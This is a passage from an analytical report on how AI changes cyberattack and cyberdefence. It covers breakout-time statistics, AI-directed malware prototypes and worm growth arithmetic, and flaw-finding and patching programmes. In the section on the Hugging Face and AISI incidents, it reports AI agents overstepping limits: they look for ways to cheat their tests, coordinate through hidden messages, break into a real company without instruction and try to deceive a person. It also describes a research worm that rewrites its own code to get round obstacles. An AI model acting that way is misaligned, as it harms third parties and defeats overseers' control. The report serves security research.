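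Most figures for cyberattacks in general come from security vendors, and Business Standard collects several. CrowdStrike reports that the average breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another, fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. Qualys found that attackers had begun exploiting 46 of 52 flaws before organisations finished installing the fixes, and that in half the cases they began before the flaw was public. Fortinet says attacks often begin within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a similar case from late 2025, where attackers exploited a flaw in a popular software framework within days.

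These figures all indicate that defenders have little time, but they don't measure damage or show how much of the change is due to AI. CrowdStrike's series begins before today's AI models existed, and it covers only intrusions that the company saw. A stolen password can also make an intruder faster without AI. Qualys sets a demanding standard, because some organisations take months to finish installing a fix, and its 52 flaws are a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands disclosed each year.

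*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published in The Record in September 2026, reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is important evidence against the view that better flaw-finding leads directly to more harm. But the article gives no figures for attacks, and attacks need not rise in step with fixes. One AI-assisted search can lead to hundreds of fixes, while an attacker may need only one flaw, or none if a password is weak. The article's observation also covers only about three months. The NCSC's jump in reports of AI-assisted attacks came later, in November, so the summer pattern may not have lasted.

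### Why has there not been more damage?

Delay may be part of the answer. Anthropic found cyber misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Attackers in the recorded cases therefore mostly used weaker models than those that scored highest in tests. Criminals also need time to build tools around a model. Methods that Anthropic first saw a state group use in 2025 spread to lone operators within about a year.

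Many attacks may also have gone undetected. Amazon, Gambit and Google each learned about a campaign from material that the attackers had left in the open, and Anthropic relied on its own usage records. A careful attacker running an open-weight model on a private computer would leave neither kind of evidence, so the public cases probably make AI-assisted attackers look clumsier than they are. But undetected attacks can't explain the absence of widespread destruction. Although a spy can stay in a network unnoticed for years, hospital staff notice at once when their computers stop working.

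Criminals may find it hard to turn access into money. They have to persuade the victim to pay, or find a buyer for the data, and then collect without getting caught. AI can speed up a break-in, but that doesn't make the victim more willing to pay. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies it was also extorting, which suggests that extortion alone wasn't making it rich. The Indian cases are worrying because an attacker who can trigger a payment directly doesn't need to persuade anyone.

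Lack of motive is the most convincing explanation for the absence of large-scale destruction. The attackers in these cases mostly wanted secrets, money or political influence. Spies lose their source if they destroy the network, and extortionists need a victim who can still pay. Members of one criminal group claimed that they could control the current in electric-car chargers in people's homes, but Anthropic does not report that they did so. The lack of motive in these cases is little reassurance about a Type-1 vulnerability, since a few people with other aims could gain the same access.

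Safeguards have made some difference. Claude's refusals slowed the attackers in Mexico by 40 minutes, though that matters little in an operation that lasts for weeks. Bans interrupted many of the other campaigns, but the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from other customers. The lack of known cyber misuse of Anthropic's strongest models is better evidence that safeguards help, although the company is reporting on its own products and had also limited who could use some of them.

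Ordinary defence clearly stopped some attacks. GTG-1002 failed against most of its targets, and the FortiGate attackers gave up when they met well-maintained systems. Defence explains the failures at particular organisations better than it explains the total, because many organisations still have weak passwords.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What would support it |
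|---|---|
| Delay | Losses rise some months after attackers get each new capability |
| Undetected attacks | Investigators who search randomly chosen networks find many old intrusions |
| Difficulty of making money | Break-ins rise much faster than ransom payments |
| Lack of motive | Attackers often gain the power to do severe damage and don't use it |
| Safeguards | Attacks jump when open-weight models match today's restricted ones |
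| Effective defence | Attempts rise but a smaller share succeed, especially at well-protected organisations |

Ransomware figures would help most if they separated the number of victims from the amount paid. If victims doubled while total payments stayed level, ransomware would appear to be growing by one measure and flat by the other. To count attempts, researchers could use honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks whether or not anyone reports them. They would need to keep the same decoys in place for years, so that a rise in recorded attacks could not come from adding more decoys.

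If attacks jump soon after open-weight models as capable as Astra arrive, perhaps in 2027, that would suggest that safeguards had been holding attackers back. Attacks could also rise then because people take time to adopt new capabilities, so investigators would need to know which models the attackers had used. If attacks with closed models rose just as fast, safeguards would be a poor explanation for why there had been fewer attacks before.

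To judge whether attacks are getting closer to Bostrom's threshold, researchers would also need to know how many organisations each attack disables and how long recovery takes. Few public reports on AI-assisted attacks include either.

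## Could malware directed by AI spread without a human operator?

In most of the attacks described so far, a person chose the targets or stepped in at important points. Malware that spread by itself would need a person only to release it, so the number of victims would no longer depend on how many hours the attacker could work. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, built at the University of Toronto. When released in a closed test network, it took control of about 70% of the machines in a week.

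Criminals and spies seem to be some way behind. In July 2026 security specialists told Business Standard that fully autonomous attacks had not yet arrived. One of them, Suchit Karnik of RAH Infotech, thought the immediate threat was a single person supervising AI agents that attack many targets.

### Three uses of AI in malware

The simplest way to use AI for malware is to have a model write it. The finished program runs without the model and behaves like any other malware. Most of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI in this way.

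Other malware uses a model while it is running. It sends the model built-in instructions, written in ordinary language, and runs the code that comes back. The code can differ on every machine, so antivirus software that looks for known malicious code has more trouble detecting it. But the malware's author still decides in advance what the program does and in what order.

In autonomous malware, an attacker gives a model a goal and some tools, and the model chooses targets and actions based on what it finds on each machine, without a human directing each step.

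A prototype from New York University, widely known as PromptLock, falls between the last two kinds. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype, which was built to test whether a model could run a ransomware attack, in which malware locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. The program surveys the machine, looks for valuable files, attacks them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. These four stages are fixed, but a model writes the code for each one as the program runs, and decides whether to lock, copy or destroy the files. The researchers tried it in test environments representing a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They found that freely available models could write working parts of the attack and keep it going without a person, although the models refused some tasks.

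PromptLock cannot spread. Its designers deliberately left out movement between networks, and they assumed that the attacker was already on the machine and that the machine could reach a model over the internet. The experiment is evidence that a model can direct the damage at the end of an attack, but it doesn't indicate how many machines such an attack could reach.

### Why one patch can stop a classic worm

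From an infected machine, a worm looks for other machines it can reach, tries an attack that its author built in, and copies itself wherever the attack works. Each copy then does the same. The author does almost no work after creating the first copy, which is how WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of machines within days.

Every copy of a classic worm exploits the same few flaws, so patching those flaws makes a machine immune to every copy. WannaCry and NotPetya exploited the same flaw, and they did so much damage because many organisations had not installed a patch that had been available for months before either worm appeared.

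Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many new infections each copy causes before someone removes it. Epidemiologists use the same idea for diseases. A worm spreads if

attempts per day × chance of success × days before removal > 1

Suppose each copy attacks 20 machines a day, 1% of the attacks succeed, and defenders remove each copy after three days. Each copy then causes 20 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.6 new infections on average, and the outbreak dies out. If it started with 100 machines, it would infect about 250 in all. If AI doubled the chance of success to 2%, each copy would cause 1.2 new infections and the outbreak would grow. The same 100 machines would lead to about 3,800 new infections in the twentieth generation alone. Defenders could make the outbreak shrink again by removing each copy after two days instead of three, which would cut new infections per copy to 0.8.

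A worm can still die out by chance when the figure is above 1. At 1.2, a worm released on a single machine dies out about 68% of the time, because defenders may remove the first few copies before they infect anything. If the attacker starts with ten machines, that chance falls to about 2%. An outbreak also slows down as it runs out of targets. If every cleaned machine stays immune, an outbreak that starts at 1.2 will infect roughly 31% of the vulnerable machines before dying out.

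Now suppose the program can look for a different weakness on each machine, that ten weaknesses are equally common, and that each vulnerable machine has one of them. A classic worm built for one weakness can infect a tenth of these machines, and a patch for that weakness, installed everywhere, would end the outbreak. A program that can exploit all ten would lose only a tenth of its targets to the same patch. If each copy of this program had been causing two new infections, it would now cause 1.8, and defenders would have to fix five of the ten weaknesses before the outbreak stopped growing.

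This flexibility makes each attempt slower, because a model has to study its target first, while a classic worm tries the same attack on one machine after another as fast as the network allows. AI may therefore raise each attempt's chance of success but lower the number of attempts per day, and the growth condition depends on both.

### A week in a simulated company

Guan and colleagues set up 33 virtual machines to represent a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. They gave each machine at least one weakness. Some were known software flaws, and others were common mistakes such as an unchanged factory password. In each of 15 trials, they released one copy of their worm and left it alone for seven days. The trials used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

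On average, the worm identified the weaknesses in 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% seems to be a share of the 31.3 machines with identified weaknesses.

Only 44% of the small model's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. In about two-thirds of the failures, it had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. The worm compensated by retrying, since another copy might succeed where one had failed. Three independent attempts would have an 82% chance of at least one success, but repeated attempts helped less than that because some machines were much harder to take over than others.

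Three extra machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up public information about these flaws, and it took control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It was therefore not limited to flaws covered in the model's training, and its author would not need to write a new version for each new flaw. The worm did not have to find any zero-days, and Guan and colleagues point out that most real attacks exploit weaknesses defenders already know about.

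The worm would find it harder to spread through real networks. Every machine in the test had a weakness the worm could use, any machine could reach any other, and no security software was running to stop it. Guan and colleagues say that even basic segmentation, which divides a network so that an infected machine can reach only some of the others, would substantially limit the spread. They also chose not to let the worm hide, so it left plenty of traces for a security team to find.

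Nobody removed any copies during the test, so it provides no evidence about the third term in the growth condition. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. That would give an alert defender time to act, although faster processors and better models will shorten the delay. The number of infected machines rose at a fairly steady rate before levelling off. It would have accelerated if each copy had kept causing new infections at the same rate. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show that acceleration, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger outbreak would grow exponentially.

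The researchers released the paper while it was still under peer review. They also withheld the code and the name of the model to avoid helping attackers, which makes the results hard to check. David Lie, a professor at the same university who did not take part in the study, calls it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

### The model has to run somewhere

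A classic worm is a small program that can run on almost any computer. A capable language model needs far more memory and processing power than most office or home computers have, so a worm that relies on one needs access to more powerful hardware.

If the worm uses a commercial AI service, the provider may notice the requests and close the account, which would disable every copy that depends on it. Raz and colleagues used only open models in their tests, partly because commercial providers block such requests and can suspend the customer. An attacker could run an open-weight model on a rented server, but that costs money, and defenders who trace the server can block it or have it shut down.

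The Toronto worm was meant to avoid both problems by running its model on victims' machines. Copies on machines without a suitable processor would send their requests to copies on machines that had one. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, told the University of Toronto that once someone had launched such a worm, the cost "would drop to nearly zero".

The experiments support only part of this claim. Five of the 33 machines counted as having a suitable processor, but the researchers did not have enough hardware to run every network that way, so they ran the model on a shared pool of their own processors throughout the main tests. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a newly captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts. The spread and the setup each worked, but the main tests did not show a worm spreading through a network on stolen computing alone. Guan and colleagues acknowledge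 that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who started with one suitable machine.

A shortage of processors could stop an outbreak even if the attacks worked well. Suppose that one suitable processor can support 100 attempts a day, divided among all the copies that rely on it. If one infected machine in five has such a processor, each copy can make 20 attempts a day, as in the earlier example. If one in 50 has one, each copy can make only two, and the number of new infections per copy falls from 1.2 to 0.12. Defenders also have the best chance of detecting the malware on machines with these processors, because owners tend to notice when an expensive machine is suddenly busy all night. This protection will weaken as small models improve and ordinary computers become able to run them.

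AISI has tested whether models can copy themselves to new computers. The models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. To replicate in practice, a model would have to obtain computing power, install a working copy there and keep its access, and failure at any point would end the attempt. If there were four stages and the model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The Toronto worm did better at copying itself, succeeding on 88% of the machines it had taken over, but its designers had given it ready-made tools.

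### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of its safeguards to see what the models could do, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

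Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and in the process found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

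The agents divided up the work to some extent. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances at their own exercise, because the results would help the rest. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that no single agent could have reached. But the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts, and by the end of the period METR studied, they had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

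The attack moved much faster than OpenAI's response. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same tests on 27 June, but staff decided that they did not need to stop it. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Defenders can remove a program within three days only if they understand what it is.

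The two accounts differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the exercises. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, since many were already confident that their exercise had no solution. METR had access to more than a thousand full records, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and METR relied heavily on AI to read the records.

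This was not a worm, because OpenAI had started all of the agents itself and the models kept running on its computers. The number of agents therefore did not depend on how many machines they broke into. Neither account gives the full cost of the computing power, but METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits just to analyse what had happened, which suggests that few criminals could afford to run a group of this size on a commercial service. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could shut the models down, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the main one. It could not have done that with copies of an open-weight model on strangers' computers.

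Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. A malicious operator would give agents a different goal, and the incident provides no direct evidence of how much damage they would then do. It does show that a large group of agents can break into a real company's systems and widen its access without a person directing each step. OpenAI expects attackers to use such groups deliberately and calls this a credible near-term threat.

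### A smaller case with open internet access

AISI had a milder version of the same problem. It ran one security challenge 122 times and found that agents had taken unrequested actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the filters that normally block misuse, took the other two.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. According to Scientific American, the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, and the person one agent tried to deceive rejected the code it sent. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The 10 runs are 8% of the total, but they all involved the same challenge and one model took nearly all of the actions, so the 8% figure can't be used to estimate how often agents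 misbehave in general.

Some of the agents left accounts and other materials online that later agents could reuse. Similarly, at OpenAI, one agent left messages that let others build on its work. Cleaning up after malware of this kind may therefore require finding what it left on other people's services as well as removing every running copy. In both incidents, the people who had started the agents were able to stop them, so neither shows that agents could keep running despite a determined effort to remove them.

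### One release, many incidents

A program that spreads by itself lets a few people carry out many attacks. In the earlier calculation, halving world output would take about 6,000 attacks a year on the scale of NotPetya. If each release did 100 times as much damage as NotPetya, 60 a year would be enough, and a few dozen people could manage that.

But NotPetya also spread by itself, and the $10 billion of damage it caused includes the losses of every company it reached. An AI-directed worm would have to do far more damage than earlier worms to bring the world closer to Bostrom's threshold. Taking control of more machines would not be enough if their owners could restore them within a few days.

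AI would most plausibly make a worm much worse by prolonging recovery. Once companies had patched the flaws that NotPetya used, they could reconnect their machines with little risk of reinfection. If a worm could come back through a different weakness, they might have to keep systems offline for much longer, or clean them several times. Long recovery times greatly reduce the number of attacks needed to hold down world output. To have this effect for years, though, the worm would have to keep causing more than one new infection per copy while defenders studied it, divided up their networks and guarded the processors it needed. No experiment has come close to testing whether a worm could do this.

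Self-spreading malware could also do more harm than its author intended, as NotPetya may have done when it spread beyond Ukraine. The argument for a Type-1 vulnerability normally depends on the few people who want to destroy civilisation, but criminals who only want money could also cause a disaster this way. If 10,000 criminals a year each released an AI-directed worm, and one release in 10,000 got badly out of control, there would be one such disaster a year on average, even if nobody intended it.

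Most criminals would have good reason to avoid this, because an uncontrolled outbreak attracts the police and ruins victims who might otherwise have paid. A careful author could restrict the worm to certain targets or make every copy delete itself after a set date. But the OpenAI and AISI agents went well beyond their assigned tasks, and the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get round an obstacle without being told to. Its designers responded by putting all their containment measures outside the machines it could control. Someone who released a worm on the internet would have no such barrier. If even one copy removed its own expiry date, it could keep spreading after the others had deleted themselves.

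## Are defenders gaining as much as attackers?

Defenders have the same kinds of AI model as attackers and often get the strongest ones first, but they have more work to do. An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a repair, release it and get every user to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster and now helps to confirm and repair them, but people and old equipment still limit how quickly repairs are released and installed.

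### Forty-five minutes to a repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams reached the final with systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semi-final a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so older accounts of the final have lower percentages.

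The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, and each successful task cost about $152. Successful tasks also included proving that a flaw exists and correctly judging a bug report, so $152 is not the price of a repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the final at $359,000. The teams repaired 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, so they spent roughly $6,600 per flaw. A single defender would probably pay less, because the seven teams worked on the same programs and more than one could repair the same flaw.

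The systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in programs written in Java and six in programs written in C, an older language common in operating systems and small devices. CyberScoop reports that they repaired 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. This is a reason to be careful about applying the 68% to software outside the competition. It doesn't show that AI cannot repair C, because six flaws is a small sample and the teams did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

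DARPA then paid the finalists to work on important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Where Glasswing's findings pile up

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source software and publishes a running count that tracks the progress of its findings there (Anthropic, 2026).

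| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

(Maintainers are the people who look after an open-source project. The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them.)

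The outside firms have checked about 17% of the suspected flaws, and maintainers have fixed about 12% of those reported to them. Anthropic says human checking is the bottleneck. It also hasn't yet reported some confirmed flaws, for lack of capacity.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It says that only 217 findings have been fixed, and that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after early September but only 15 fixes. The German writer Patrick Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, but even by that count, seven out of eight reported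 flaws remain open as far as Anthropic knows.

Another of VulnCheck's criticisms seems mistaken. The ledger's count of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The rise shows that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice.

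VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or equally that maintainers fixed them in time, which was the purpose of looking for them.

Checking takes so long partly because the models overrate what they find. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings its outside firms checked were real, but that figure includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the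 other nine. This is a small sample from one project, but each rejected report still took up a maintainer's time.

### Companies that repair their own code

Results look much better where the finder and the fixer work for the same organisation. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla has fixed the 271 flaws it found in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. About 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual in one release, and Microsoft said its patch numbers would keep growing for some time. The model's vendor chose these examples, and the 10,000 flaws were found but not necessarily fixed.

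According to the same update, business customers used an ordinary Claude model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Maintainers of open-source projects had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, although a stronger model had found those. Anthropic doesn't say how severe the 2,100 were, so the two groups of flaws may differ. It attributes the gap to the fact that the companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a careful process of private disclosure. If that is right, the number of people available to make repairs matters more than which model found the flaws.

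Governments can get similar results. Two British pilot programmes have helped find and patch more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

### Are the flaws running out?

Garfinkel and Dafoe hope that defenders will eventually win the search for flaws, but that depends on there being few left to find. There is little sign yet that mature software is reaching that point. Mozilla's security engineers have worked on Firefox for two decades, yet Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws as Claude Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier. Serious flaws can also go unnoticed in old code. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* gives the example of Shellshock, which was discovered in 2014 in a line of code from 1989.

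New kinds of search explain part of this. The older automated method, fuzzing, feeds a program malformed data until it crashes. It misses flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one that lets the wrong person read a file. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, says its AI system NOVA found 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects over two months. Only 8% belonged to the categories that fuzzers handle well, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Unit 42 has not named the projects, so outsiders cannot check the total.

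The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws, there are probably about 200 in all if 50 are the same, but there may be 10,000 if only one is. Only 85 of NOVA's findings matched a publicly documented flaw, but this is weak evidence that many flaws remain. NOVA searched current code, from which maintainers had presumably removed many of the documented flaws, so the overlap was likely to be small however many were left.

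Linux looks more like the first case. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, said in May 2026 that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The duplicate reports are mildly good news for defence, since attackers with those tools would presumably find many of the same flaws. But they may only mean that researchers have already found the flaws that today's tools can detect, and the Firefox figures suggest that a stronger model can find a new set.

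Defenders can gain a lot before the supply of flaws runs out. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for RUSI by Aybars Tuncdogan, cites RAND research which found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. A spy agency loses an exploit from its stockpile whenever a defender independently finds and fixes the flaw it relies on.

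### A fix that nobody has installed

A released patch helps attackers as well as users until everyone has installed it. Unit 42 puts the average time to install a patch at 55 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the AI Cyber Challenge, who puts the average at 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

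These delays limit the benefit of writing patches faster. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. With 55 days for installation, the total is 69 days. If AI cut the two weeks to 45 minutes, the total would fall by about a fifth. For a hospital that takes 491 days to install the patch, it would fall by less than 3%. In both cases, attackers would still have as long as before to learn from the patch between its release and its installation.

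One repair can also require several others. NOVA found 1,280 flaws in packages that other programs build on, and 4,141 places where another program's code reached a vulnerable package. Fixing a package does not protect the users of a program that depends on it until that program's developers adopt the new version.

A mean of 55 days can include both a phone that updates itself overnight and a server that nobody has updated for years. The share of users who install each fix before the first attack would be more useful, but neither average provides it. Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed the fixes for the flaws it counts as patched.

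### What defenders can do that attackers cannot

Defenders have advantages of their own. A company has its own source code, plans of its network and records of normal activity, most of which an intruder has to steal or guess. It can also test software and fix the flaws it finds before anyone outside has access. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to make systems harder to attack, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response.

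Developers can also give defenders a capability without handing over the model. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's Claude Security service now scans customers' code with the restricted model Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers never operate the model directly, and a person has to approve each fix.

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron sketched four phases in which such tools might develop. First, AI makes individual researchers more productive. Second, companies make searching for flaws a routine operation. Third, AI finds and repairs flaws while software is being written, before anyone uses it. Fourth, organisations repair the software they run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the makers. The essay calls all of this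 speculation. A year later, the first two phases look familiar and Claude Security resembles an early form of the third. The fourth would do most to reduce delays in installing fixes, but it raises difficult questions, such as who pays when a customer's own patch breaks a supplier's product.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks this kind of difficulty gives attackers the advantage. In a September 2026 blog post called "One does not simply defend agentically", he wrote that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", as Martin reports. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defending agent often has no such signal, and it acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect. A bad patch or firewall rule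 can cause the outage the defender was trying to prevent, so someone has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

Attackers can tolerate a much higher failure rate than defenders can. An attacking agent that fails 99% of the time still breaks in about ten times in 1,000 attempts. A defending agent that makes 1,000 changes a day and gets 99.9% of them right still breaks something about once a day. One such mistake can do a lot of damage, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

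Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* that attackers can't simply leave an AI agent unsupervised either. It might scan the wrong target or leave evidence, and the attacker could go to prison. His objection fits ordinary criminals, but it applies much less to state hackers whose government protects them, and hardly at all to the apocalyptic residual.

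Chismon's argument is also weaker for some kinds of defence than for others. A software maker can test a repair on a copy of its program and discard the copy if the repair fails, but the operator of a hospital network has no such copy to test on. Chismon recommends that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports for human analysts. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* adds that he wants research into proving that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. For example, if AI could work out every connection that a machine will ever need, defenders could safely block all the others. Until then, he says, organisations should keep improving their security in the traditional way.

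### The hard cases

Volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on. Tom's Hardware describes a survey of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. If each message takes three hours to check, checking alone has gone from 27 hours a month to 210, which is more than a full-time job. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

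Defenders are getting help, though it doesn't always meet their needs. At least five industry projects to support open-source security appeared within two months in 2026, and in July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting and repair of flaws. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers. These credits can pay for drafting and testing repairs, but not for the time volunteers spend reviewing the results.

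Hospitals depend on equipment that must keep running, which helps to explain the 491 days. But Trail of Bits, which came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, is working with the US health department on medical devices, and one of its engineers told Cybersecurity Dive that the project had fixed many flaws. The company had to build a new system because the software in such devices usually comes as machine code, which is hard for today's models to interpret.

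Most small firms don't write software, so flaw-finding tools do little for them directly. They need someone to install updates, set up secure logins and notice an intruder. According to ITPro's account of the NCSC's annual report, even among large organisations 88% of incidents begin in one of four ways, and two of those, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, don't require a software flaw. But a small firm that rents its email and file storage from a big provider gets that provider's repairs automatically. For many small firms, this may be the largest benefit AI brings to their defence.

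Industrial control systems are the hardest case for defenders. Many in the energy sector were built before anyone expected to connect them to the internet, and some can't run modern security software or accept patches at all. Operators also tend to have customised equipment, which makes repairs hard to test. The AI Cyber Challenge systems can check their own patches, which should help here, but few operators have tried them. Theori, the team that came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organisations when Cybersecurity Dive spoke to it. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander blamed slow adoption and the difficulty of getting permission. Customised equipment also gives some protection, because an attack designed for one plant may not work at another. AI could erode that protection if it made each plant easy to study.

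### Is the danger temporary?

Tuncdogan expects the danger to be greatest during the transition. He points out that in the 2000s, people worried about easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit, sqlmap and Burp Suite. Attackers adopted them, but so did defenders, who used them to test their own systems. The tools became standard on both sides, and human skill still decided who did better. He thinks AI will follow the same course.

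The comparison is encouraging for organisations that adapt quickly, and this time developers have given chosen defenders a head start with the strongest AI models, whereas anyone could download Metasploit. But the older tools mainly automated techniques that specialists already understood. AI can find new flaws and choose what to do next, and it improves so fast that defenders may not finish adapting to one model before the next arrives. If a much stronger model arrived every six months, an organisation that installs fixes in 55 days would have four months to spare before the next one, while an organisation that takes 491 days would always be two or three models behind.

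Well-resourced defenders are therefore probably gaining as much as attackers in the software they write, and could gain more once they routinely find flaws before release. They are weaker when they run large live networks, where Chismon's argument is strongest. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that the situation favours attackers overall and may do so for some time. The repair figures from Mozilla and from Anthropic's business customers are good evidence that this is not true for every defender.

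Poorly resourced defenders are falling behind. Attackers can find their weaknesses more easily, but there are no more people to fix them than before. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said at the launch of its annual review that attackers can now discover and exploit weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" at a scale once unimaginable, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. Poorly resourced defenders include hospitals and parts of the energy system, where failures can kill people and equipment can take a long time to replace. An attacker who wanted to do lasting damage would have more reason to target these than Firefox.

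## Does AI make mass-casualty biological attack cheap?

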